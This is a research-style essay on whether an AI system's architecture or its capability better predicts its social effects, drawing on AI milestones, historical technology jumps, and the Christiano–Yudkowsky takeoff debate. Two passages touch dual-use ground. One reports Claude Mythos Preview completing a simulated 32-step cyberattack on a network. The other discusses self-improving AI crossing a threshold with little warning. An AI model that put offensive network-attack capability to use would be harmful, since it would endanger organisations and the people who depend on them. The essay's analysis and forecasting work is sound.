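The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not about the technology they adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the speed and still be wrong to class AI with electricity, which did not do people's thinking for them. She also notes that surveys of adults leave out companies that build AI into their own software, and so may miss some of the heaviest use. Her main objection counts against the claim that AI is "normal" in the long run, but much less against their claim about the next few years. She accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

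Some effects hardly depend on adoption. A hospital that has never bought an AI system can lose its patient records to a criminal who uses one. The criminal doesn't need management approval, staff training or a change in the law, so the first serious misuse of a new capability could come very soon after it appears. Institutions still affect how much damage follows, because a hospital that fixes software flaws within a day is a harder target than one that takes six months.

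This suggests using different predictors for different effects. For cyberattacks, the most informative single fact is probably the capability of the best system an attacker can get. The time it took to install the last new records system would be a better predictor of hospital productivity than AI capability.

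## Past jumps in AI and what followed them

Recent sales, survey and payroll data can't show how a change of architecture affects society, because nearly every system behind them was a transformer. Earlier advances had more varied causes. Some came from a new design, others from training an old design with more data or computing power, and others from giving people easier access to an existing model. Companies often made several of these changes at once, so comparing what followed is only a rough test of which one mattered.

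### Image recognition in 2012

In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. An answer was wrong if none of the program's five best guesses was correct. The 2010 winner got 28.2% wrong, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the best error rate before 2012 was 25.8%, and that nobody had yet entered a deep neural network. AlexNet, the only deep neural network entered in 2012, got 16.4% wrong, or 15.3% with extra training images. The runner-up got 26.2% wrong.

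AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type of design from the 1980s that most computer-vision researchers had abandoned. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton credit fast graphics processors and very large sets of labelled images, both of which had only recently become available. The 2010 ImageNet contest had about 1.46 million images, while the best-known of the older contests had fewer than 20,000 that year. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network on two graphics cards in five to six days. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates that this took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken an ordinary processor well over a month.

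They also improved the design. A simpler activation function let a small test network reach the same training error six times faster, and they write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. Better processors and a better design both made it practical to train the network, and the contest result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Design clearly mattered in the next two years, when the contest's training data stayed the same. AlexNet had eight layers, and one of the best entries of 2014 had 19. The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained person. Russakovsky and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of data and method in the related task of finding every object in a picture. The best score on that task rose from 22.6 to 43.9 between 2013 and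 2014. In the models they checked, extra data added only about one to four points, while one team's improved method added almost six on the same data.

Other researchers adopted deep learning quickly, and by 2014 nearly every ImageNet entry used it. The wider economy changed much more slowly. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu wrote in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2018) that nobody had found AI's contribution in measures of overall productivity. They thought that turning better vision into self-driving cars or new roles for radiologists would often be costly and slow. Average ImageNet scores also hid large weaknesses in some categories. Even in the best results of 2012 to 2014 for each category, accuracy was 41 points lower in the hardest category than in the easiest, which would matter a great deal to a company that needed to recognise objects in the hardest one.

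### Translation on eBay, without a neural network

Translation can have much quicker effects, because a website can replace one translation program with another without asking its customers to do anything. In 2014 eBay replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator with its own program for translating searches and item titles. The new program translated phrase by phrase, using statistics from eBay's data and the web, together with some hand-written rules. Three language experts judged translations of the 500 most common searches, and by majority vote they accepted 84.4% of Bing's and 91.4% of eBay's. For example, Bing had translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while eBay's program gave "women's clothing".

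eBay introduced the program in Latin America in May 2014. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared American exports on eBay to Spanish-speaking countries there with exports to countries that didn't get the program. In simplified form, their equation is

log(exports) = β × (country has the program) + country effect + month effect + exchange-rate effect

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as Peru and Canada, and the month effect accounts for anything that changes sales everywhere, such as Christmas. β is the effect of the program after accounting for both. For the number of items, it was 0.175 over the six months before and after the change, and 0.209 over the twelve months before and after.

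Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these figures as increases of 17.5% and 20.9%. The effect was smaller in dollars, and it fell to 12% or 13% when they compared against American exports outside eBay. The journal version, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), gives an increase of 10.9%, which is the safer figure to use.

The effect was larger for cheap items, items with long titles and inexperienced buyers. This fits the idea that better translation caused the rise, since a bad translation is most likely to stop a sale in those cases. The rise was still small relative to the whole economy. eBay accounted for 1.38% of American exports in the kinds of goods it sells. If its share of exports to Latin America was the same and the extra sales did not replace others, a 10.9% rise on eBay would increase American exports of those goods to the region by about 0.15%.

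This is good evidence for the capability view. eBay used an established statistical method to improve accuracy by seven points, and trade changed within months as a result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that buyers care about a translation's quality, not whether a person or a machine produced it, and buyers would presumably care even less about which kind of machine it was.

### Google Translate changes its design twice

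In 2016 Google moved its translation service from phrase-based statistics to an LSTM, a neural network design from 1997. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, explain that such networks had rarely been practical for a large service because they were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of a sentence.

BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, scores how closely a translation matches one written by a person. On a standard English–French test, the older phrase-based method had scored 37.0 and an earlier LSTM 31.5. Google's LSTM scored 38.95, so the same basic architecture could score clearly below the older method or above it. Google's network had eight layers to read the sentence and eight to write the translation. It used shortcuts between layers, because ordinary stacks of LSTM layers became very hard to train at that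 depth, and it split rare words into pieces. Training it for English–French took 96 graphics processors about six days. Hardware also limited the design. Only the bottom layer read the sentence in both directions, because doing this in every layer would have left most of the processors idle.

Google said that the new system made about 60% fewer errors. The figure doesn't come from counting mistakes. People rated translations from 0 to 6, and Wu and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new one had closed. For English to Spanish, that is

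(5.428 − 4.885) / (5.504 − 4.885) ≈ 88%

and for Chinese to English it is 60%. The average ratings themselves rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points. This is a large improvement given how well human translators scored, but the test used isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites and can't show how well the system translated a contract or a novel.

*AI-Driven Human Task Substitution* examines a large online market for freelancers and finds that the 2016 system reduced demand for ordinary translation but had no detectable effect on "transcreation", which means adapting material such as advertisements to another culture. ChatGPT later reduced demand for both, and by more than the 2016 system had. ChatGPT had a different architecture, but it could also follow instructions about tone and audience, and this difference in capability is enough to explain its wider effect.

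Figures for the whole profession are harder to interpret. Michigan Public (2024) cites official statistics showing that the number of American translators and interpreters grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018. Most of that decade came before the 2016 neural system, so the figure shows little about its effect. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets after Google Translate became an app in 2010 and found lower translator employment where people used it more. Both findings can be true because overall demand for translation could have grown while some of the added work was done by machine.

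On Wikipedia, neural translation had a large effect only after editors got easier access to it. The site added Google's system to its tool for translating articles in January 2019, more than two years after Google introduced it. Zhu and Walker (2026), in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, estimate that this raised the creation of translated content by 139%. The largest language editions gained three to four times as much as mid-sized ones and over ten times as much as the smallest, probably because they had more editors to check the drafts. Every edition got the same technology, so neither its architecture nor its general quality can explain these differences, although its accuracy also varied between languages. The extra articles drew an estimated 12.3 million page views over two years, very few for a site with billions of views a month.

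Google's second change to Translate came after the invention of the transformer. *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) describes a system in which a transformer reads the sentence and a recurrent network writes the translation. Google's tests had suggested that most of the transformer's advantage came from the reading half, and a recurrent network was much faster than a transformer at writing. BLEU scores rose by an average of five points across more than 100 languages, about as much as in 2016.

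The transformer was only one source of the five points. Google had also collected cleaner data, created artificial examples and trained one very large model on many languages together. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Google researchers applied newer training techniques to a recurrent network, which then beat the original transformer on two standard tests. The effects outside Google are also hard to separate by cause, because Wikipedia's editors were using the service while these improvements arrived, and the improvements may have contributed to the later part of the 139%.

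### AlphaFold 2 and protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which biologists want to know because it affects what the protein does. Every two years, teams compete to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the first version of DeepMind's AlphaFold scored a little under 60 out of 100 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, DeepMind reported that AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

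DeepMind had designed the new network specifically for proteins. It compares the target protein with related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they are probably close in the folded shape. The network keeps one table of these related sequences and another of all pairs of positions, and uses attention to pass information between them. It also accounts for geometric constraints, such as the fact that if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C. A final part places the atoms in space, and the network then feeds its answer back in several times to improve it.

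The data had changed much less than the design. DeepMind relied mostly on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had collected over five decades, though it also trained the network on some of its own predictions. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. Even if the chips ran at top speed throughout, that is under 3% of the operations OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3, released the same year. Of these examples, this one gives the strongest evidence that architecture matters, because a new design produced a very large gain with modest computing power. DeepMind's lead in the basic method was short, however, as the University of Washington came close to the same accuracy in mid-2021 with a network that used some similar ideas.

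Few biologists could use AlphaFold2 until July 2021, when DeepMind published its code and over 350,000 predicted protein structures. A year later, DeepMind had published more than 200 million. Two of the company's scientists shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in October 2024. By then, over two million people had used the system, according to the Nobel committee. Its effect on medicine will take longer to measure, since finding a protein's shape is an early step in developing a drug and clinical trials still take years.

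In 2020, anyone who knew either AlphaFold 2's design or the list of tasks it could perform could have predicted that it would affect biology and not office work. So even here, it isn't clear that architecture adds much once capability is known. Knowing the architecture could have helped earlier, because someone who understood why the 2018 design used evolutionary information poorly might have expected a better one to make a large difference.

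### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI changed the architecture of its GPT models very little between 2019 and 2020. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. OpenAI's 2020 paper describes the design as the same except that some layers used a sparser form of attention. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, so by the usual rule its training took

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

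On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 was right 63% of the time and GPT-3 76%. GPT-3 reached 86% when its prompt included a few examples. This ability to pick up a task from examples, without any change to the weights, mattered more than the gain on any one test because programmers could now use the same model for many kinds of work.

GPT-3's immediate effect was modest. OpenAI began selling access to it in June 2020, and nine months later reported that more than 300 applications used it and that it produced 4.5 billion words a day. That was a respectable new business, but most people had never heard of GPT-3.

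ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, reached many more people. OpenAI had adapted it from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. Two days before the launch, the company had released a closely related model to paying programmers. ChatGPT was free, required no programming and allowed follow-up questions. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

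ChatGPT differed from earlier models mainly in its interface, but OpenAI had also trained the model on human ratings of its answers to make it better at following instructions and holding a conversation. In OpenAI's earlier work on this method, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A benchmark of factual knowledge would have missed much of this improvement. But programmers had been able to pay for access to models with similar training since January 2022, and those models had not had a comparable effect.

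Price was part of the change. In March 2023 OpenAI offered programmers the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 model. A company that found automatic replies to customers too expensive in January might have found them worthwhile in March, even though the answers were about as good as before. Under this report's definition, a lower price counts as higher capability, but a free web page that anyone can use fits less easily.

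### Training for step-by-step reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, an earlier model, scored 12% on a difficult American school mathematics competition and that o1 scored 74%. OpenAI didn't publish the design of either model, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the training method.

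The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a much better test in January 2025. It took a finished language model, V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with no change in architecture. DeepSeek later reported that this stage cost about $294,000 for its released model, R1, roughly 5% of what it had reported for training the base model. Neither figure includes earlier research and failed attempts.

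Measured progress also became faster at about this time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time of its 50% time horizon at about 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and at 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of d days means yearly growth of

2^(365/d)

which is about 3.6-fold for 196 days and 17-fold for 89. The contrast with the years before 2024 is even larger than these figures suggest, because the longer period includes the recent models.

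The 89-day doubling time is a rough estimate. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. That correction alone would lengthen the doubling time by only a few days. But later estimates by other groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, are closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, because it has too few tasks of that length.

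The timing doesn't prove that reasoning caused the acceleration. METR's faster period begins about nine months before o1-preview, and one of Epoch AI's analyses also puts the change earlier in 2024. Developers were increasing compute and improving harnesses throughout. DeepSeek's result is stronger evidence than the trends because DeepSeek compared the same network before and after training, though only on certain kinds of tasks.

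In both cases, use spread more widely after a change in price or convenience. Few ChatGPT users chose a thinking model before GPT-5 began selecting one automatically. DeepSeek offered R1 at $2.19 per million tokens of output when OpenAI charged $60 for o1, although their scores on many reasoning tests were similar. On 27 January 2025 investors cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion, largely because they feared that companies would need fewer chips. The fall reflected expectations rather than a measured change in jobs or output, and the shares later recovered. It still shows how much a lower price can affect people's plans when the best available capability has hardly changed. R1's price was low partly because V3, the model it was built on, stores less data for each token and activates only a fraction of its network. Architecture therefore affected the market, but through the model's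 cost, which investors could see without understanding the design.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

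A complete attack can become possible quite suddenly as success on individual steps improves. If each of the 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of completing them all would be p³². That chance is about 3% when p is 0.90 and about 27% when p is 0.96. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can try again, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a forecaster who saw success on individual steps rise from 90% to 96% might miss a large increase in a criminal's chance of completing the attack.

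Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected companies and organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software first. In the same month, the American treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to discuss the risk. These reactions came within days, before most people could use the model.

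Anthropic hasn't published the model's architecture, size or training compute, so the officials and banks were responding to what it could apparently do. They may also have been responding to Anthropic's warnings and the publicity. If a less famous company had reported the same test result, fewer officials might well have acted on it.

### Design, scale and access

The transformer was probably the most important new architecture of the period, but it had little immediate effect outside research. Google researchers published it in 2017, when matching its performance with an LSTM would already have taken perhaps 77 times as much computing power. Google Translate didn't use even half of the design until about 2020, and most people first noticed what it made possible in late 2022. Watching architecture has a real advantage here, because someone who recognised the transformer's importance at once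 would have had five years' warning. But they would have had to distinguish it from the many other new designs of those years, most of which led to nothing.

Large effects also followed changes that did not alter the architecture. eBay increased trade with an old statistical method, DeepSeek produced a reasoning model from a network it had already trained, and OpenAI built GPT-3 mainly by scaling up GPT-2. ChatGPT and Wikipedia's translation tool spread quickly because they gave people access to technology that had existed for months or years. AlphaFold 2 is the main counterexample. Its new design soon gave biologists protein structure predictions that had been unavailable at any price, though most of them had to wait for DeepMind to publish the results.

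These comparisons have serious limits. There are only a few cases, and they are well known because something important followed them. Less successful advances are easier to forget. For example, IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but IBM struggled to turn it into useful products for hospitals and agreed to sell much of its health business in 2022. We can't tell from a list of famous successes how often a jump in capability changes society. That would require a sample of jumps chosen without regard to what happened next.

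The delays also make it hard to attribute an effect to a single advance. A fall in translators' work in 2023 came six years after the transformer, three years after GPT-3 and a few months after ChatGPT. All three were probably necessary, so it makes little sense to divide the effect among them. It is more useful to ask which of them would have helped a forecaster predict the fall a year in advance. A 2022 test of how well GPT-3.5 adapted advertisements might have helped, but only with a good guess about how soon translators' customers would start using the model.

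| Case | Architecture | Compute, data or training | Measured capability | What followed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 | Older convolutional design with improvements | Graphics processors; over a million labelled images | Winning error from 25.8% to 16.4% in a year | Most researchers switched by 2014; no visible effect on overall productivity by 2018 |
| eBay translation, 2014 | No neural network | Statistics from eBay and web data | Accepted search translations from 84.4% to 91.4% | Exports on eBay up 10.9%, visible within months |
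| Google Translate, 2016 | Phrase-based statistics to LSTM | 96 processors for six days for one language pair | 58% to 87% of the rating gap to human translators closed | Less freelance work in 2016–17; 139% more translated Wikipedia content after 2019 |
| Google Translate, 2020 | LSTM to part transformer, part recurrent | Cleaner data; one model for many languages | Average gain of 5 BLEU points | Effect hard to separate from earlier changes |
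| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | New, built for proteins | Mostly existing data; modest compute | From just under 60 to 87 on the hardest proteins | Public database in 2021; over two million users by 2024 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3, 2020 | Almost unchanged | 117 times as many parameters | From 63% to 76% on LAMBADA | More than 300 applications within nine months |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | No known major change | Training on human ratings; free chat page | Close to models already on sale | An estimated 100 million monthly users in two months |
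| Reasoning models, 2024–25 | Unchanged in DeepSeek's test | Reinforcement learning; longer answers | From 15.6% to 71.0% in competition mathematics | Fall in Nvidia's shares in January 2025; wider use after GPT-5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Not published | Not published | First to finish a 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts | Restricted access at once; official reactions within days |

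## Jumps in other technologies and in brain evolution

Other technologies have a longer record of jumps than AI does. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results of a search of that record by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The group counted jumps whether or not they mattered. The same cases can help show whether large advances come from new designs or from enlarging old ones.

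### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. Only five have passed, so the jump is worth

(800 − 600)/2 − 5 = 95 years

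The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years and classed those of at least a hundred as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

How far ahead of the trend a technology appears depends heavily on the curve used to extend past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship size had been growing at a steady rate, it arrived about 400 years early. But the warships AI Impacts used to estimate the trend had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that fits this acceleration, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

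Measuring in years also makes large jumps hard to find in a young, fast-moving field. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in computer chess, and none in image recognition when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in the previous year, to 25.8%. At that rate, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only

25.8/2.4 − 1 ≈ 9.8 years

early. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which have no such limit, and still found no ten-year jump. But two years of results are a weak basis for any trend, and a gain of three years in one can seem very sudden to people who work in the field.

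### Ten jumps of more than a century

The study covered 37 or 38 trends (Grace gives both numbers), and ten events caused large, robust jumps. Grace leaves open how often a "new kind of thing" is responsible, so the sorting in the last column is this report's own. "New principle" means the technology worked differently from the previous record holder.

| Event | Measure | Years early | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
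| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Enlargement |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New principle |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Enlargement |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Known design, heavier cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Enlargement |
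| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | New principle |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Enlargement |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New principle |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | About 500 | New principle |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | New principle |

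Some of these choices are debatable. Djoser's builders used stone on a new scale, and the designers of the George Washington Bridge used a new theory to make it unusually thin. The second telegraph cable counts as a separate jump only because the first failed after about a month, making ships once again the fastest way to send a message. But moving one or two cases would not change the main result, which is that both new principles and larger versions of old designs produced jumps worth centuries of progress.

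Three of the five new principles were already familiar before they caused jumps. Telegraphs worked on land, planes had flown since 1903, and armies had used rockets in war. Each caused a jump once it had the range to cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend. Engineers spent 16 years making planes faster before one could cross nonstop, and that plane was about four times as fast as the best liner.

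Grace points out that someone watching rockets could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, because a missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. A forecaster who followed only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have missed both jumps. Separate trends for ships, planes and rockets would have been better. The equivalent in AI is to keep a separate scaling curve for each architecture, as Gundlach and colleagues did for LSTMs and transformers. Architecture then helps forecasters decide which capability trends to extend.

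Nuclear weapons and ceramic superconductors were harder to foresee from any trend, and a forecaster would have needed to know the physics to predict them. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, and physicists had thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and a year later they found one that worked above 90 kelvin.

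### Large jumps with small effects

Some of these jumps had little effect on society. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it as a cable-laying ship. The Paris Gun could fire a shell more than 40 kilometres into the air, but the shell was small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

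Penicillin shows the opposite pattern. AI Impacts found no abrupt change in American deaths from syphilis when doctors began to use it, and it seems to have been hardly more effective than the previous drug among patients who took their medicine. But it was much less unpleasant to take, which made treatment more likely. A test of effectiveness would not have measured that advantage, much as benchmarks did not show how a free chat page would increase the use of OpenAI's models.

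Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the main purpose of the product. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of over ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. An engineer can often push one feature far beyond its trend by sacrificing others, as the makers of the Paris Gun did, but making a product several times more valuable overall is much harder. This is a good reason to be cautious about a jump on a single AI benchmark.

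A new principle's effect on later progress may also matter more than the first jump. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace describes the general pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but it resembles the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM.

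### How common are large jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. But the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat this figure as a loose upper bound.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. He judged that 19 had a plausible jump and that 12 of those, or 24% of the list, had a big one. He then guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four technologies, or 8% of the list. The estimate is rough, since he relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgment.

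The two studies also differ in what they count as a jump. Sempere's list, reproduced in a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, credits the Wright brothers with a "Big" jump in aviation, while AI Impacts' measure of transatlantic speed shows no jump until 1919.

Sempere put the yearly chance of a jump at about 1% for technologies that have one at all. Combined with the 8% chance that a technology has one, this gives a randomly chosen technology about a 0.8% chance of a large jump in a given decade. For AI he raised the 8% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which gives between 5% and 6% a decade, but he said he had no principled method for this. GPT-3 partly influenced him, and others in the discussion objected that OpenAI had simply spent more to continue a known scaling trend.

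### Christiano and Yudkowsky on prototypes

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length how far this history applies to AI, 13 years after Yudkowsky's similar debate with Robin Hanson. Christiano expects AI's effects to grow gradually with its performance. He argues that before people can build something very valuable, they can usually build a slightly worse version that is almost as valuable. The Wright brothers' plane, for example, had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry. Few people had worked on the problem earlier because the first planes were worth so little. Where the rewards are large, many people search for improvements, so fewer big ones should be left for someone to find suddenly.

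According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now grows about 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require average growth of about 19% a year. He puts the chance of a faster change at about one in three.

Yudkowsky objects that an invention with 95% of the necessary ideas may not have even 10% of the effect. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. His best example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, n generations multiply the original number by kⁿ. After 10,000 generations, two values of k that differ by only 0.2% give

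0.999^10,000 ≈ 1/22,000

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

A nuclear chain reaction dies out below a critical threshold and grows enormously above it. Yudkowsky thinks that AI systems able to improve AI could cross a similar threshold, and that systems just short of it would give little warning.

Christiano replies that before anyone has AI that is excellent at improving AI, they will have AI that is mediocre at it, which will already speed up research. Yudkowsky answers that "before" could mean five days earlier instead of five years. The Astral Codex Ten post mostly favours Christiano, because programming tools already help AI researchers a little, and expecting a long flat stretch and then a sudden rise would require specific evidence. This seems right, since the chain reaction shows that such thresholds exist but doesn't show that AI research has one.

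Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpret the atomic bomb differently. Yudkowsky stresses that no slightly worse nuclear weapon came first. Christiano points out that the bomb took years of work and tens of billions of dollars in today's money. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to cause explosions than ordinary bombs. So the power of a single bomb jumped, while the destruction a government could buy for a given sum may have changed much less. The jump matters more to someone asking whether one plane can destroy a city than to someone estimating the cost of a whole war.

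Yudkowsky is more convincing when he argues that a smooth trend in one measure can hide a sudden change in another. For example, the test loss of language models fell steadily, but it could not be used to predict when they would write useful programs. Christiano replies by asking Yudkowsky to name the measures he cares about, such as jobs or revenue, and predicts gradual change in those too. This challenge is reasonable, but the dispute is hard to settle this way because both of them expect steady growth until shortly before any sudden change.

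If Christiano is right, forecasters can mostly ignore a new architecture until systems that use it perform well. If Yudkowsky is right, they need to understand how the systems work, because the usual measures may not show a jump coming. Even then, once a system exists and its capability is known, knowing its architecture may not help them predict its impact. Similarly, someone planning a city's defences needs to know how powerful a nuclear bomb is, but doesn't need to know whether it contains uranium or plutonium.

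### Why people and not chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, and only humans went on to build cities and spacecraft. Seven million years is 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of the history of AI research is about one year, though the Astral Codex Ten post rightly calls that comparison forced.

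Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or technology. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology might therefore have gone unused for a long time. AI companies constantly look for simple changes that would make their systems more useful, so they should miss fewer of them. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that people search this well, because they may look in the wrong place for years, as most computer-vision researchers did when they abandoned convolutional networks before 2012.

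The choice between architecture and capability depends more on what changed in humans. One explanation is that the brain grew larger. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues turned brain tissue into a uniform liquid, counted the cell nuclei in a sample and estimated the total. They found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, close to what they would expect in a primate brain of its size. Estimates for the great apes are around 30 billion. On this view, people have an enlarged version of the ordinary primate brain. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, yet only the second increase had such dramatic results. If size is the explanation, enlarging an existing design can be enough to cross an important threshold, and AI forecasters should watch compute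 and test results.

But Herculano-Houzel's work also shows that some brain designs are much easier to enlarge. A tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy but a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy. Primates therefore had a better design for large brains long before humans appeared. The total number of neurons can also be misleading. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex has about a third as many as ours.

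A second explanation is that the design of the human brain changed in some important way, perhaps to make language possible. Ngo notes that no other animal has anything close to a simple language, not even parrots, which can form words. Human infants, by contrast, learn language easily. If new circuitry made the difference, neuron counts would not reflect it, and AI forecasters should pay close attention to new architectures. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, however, because chimpanzees may not have language because they lack the circuitry, enough neurons or a reason to use the abilities they already have.

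The third explanation is accumulated culture. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, so lasting improvements have to come through the genes. Humans can teach their children, who start from what their parents knew. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also raises the question of whether humans succeeded because individuals were so much cleverer or because groups could share ideas through language. The timing suggests that culture is at least part of the explanation. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Brains changed little between the start of farming and the space age, so neither their size nor their design can easily explain humanity's most recent and largest effects.

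Culture can also take off quickly without a sudden change in anyone's brain. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals and people copy skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of learners in the chain, including the first to get it wrong, is

1/(1 − p)

That gives 10 learners when p is 0.90, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore preserve a skill for many more generations. One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the total number of skills might still grow smoothly. Ngo gave a 40% chance that culture becomes useful only once other abilities are good enough, and 45% that evolution selected for it weakly, partly because a speaker gains nothing without a listener. He gave the remaining 15% to cultural skills being too complex to evolve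 easily.

If culture is the main explanation for the human jump, what a system can learn from others and pass on is a better guide to its impact than its architecture or its own test score. Language models already learn from a vast store of human writing, so AI may have received much of the benefit of culture. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* similarly attributes the human jump to "evolution-specific reasons" and argues that AI training is unlikely to repeat it. Systems that could share everything they learned at work might still improve abruptly, but forecasters would need evidence about those systems, rather than about apes, to predict it.

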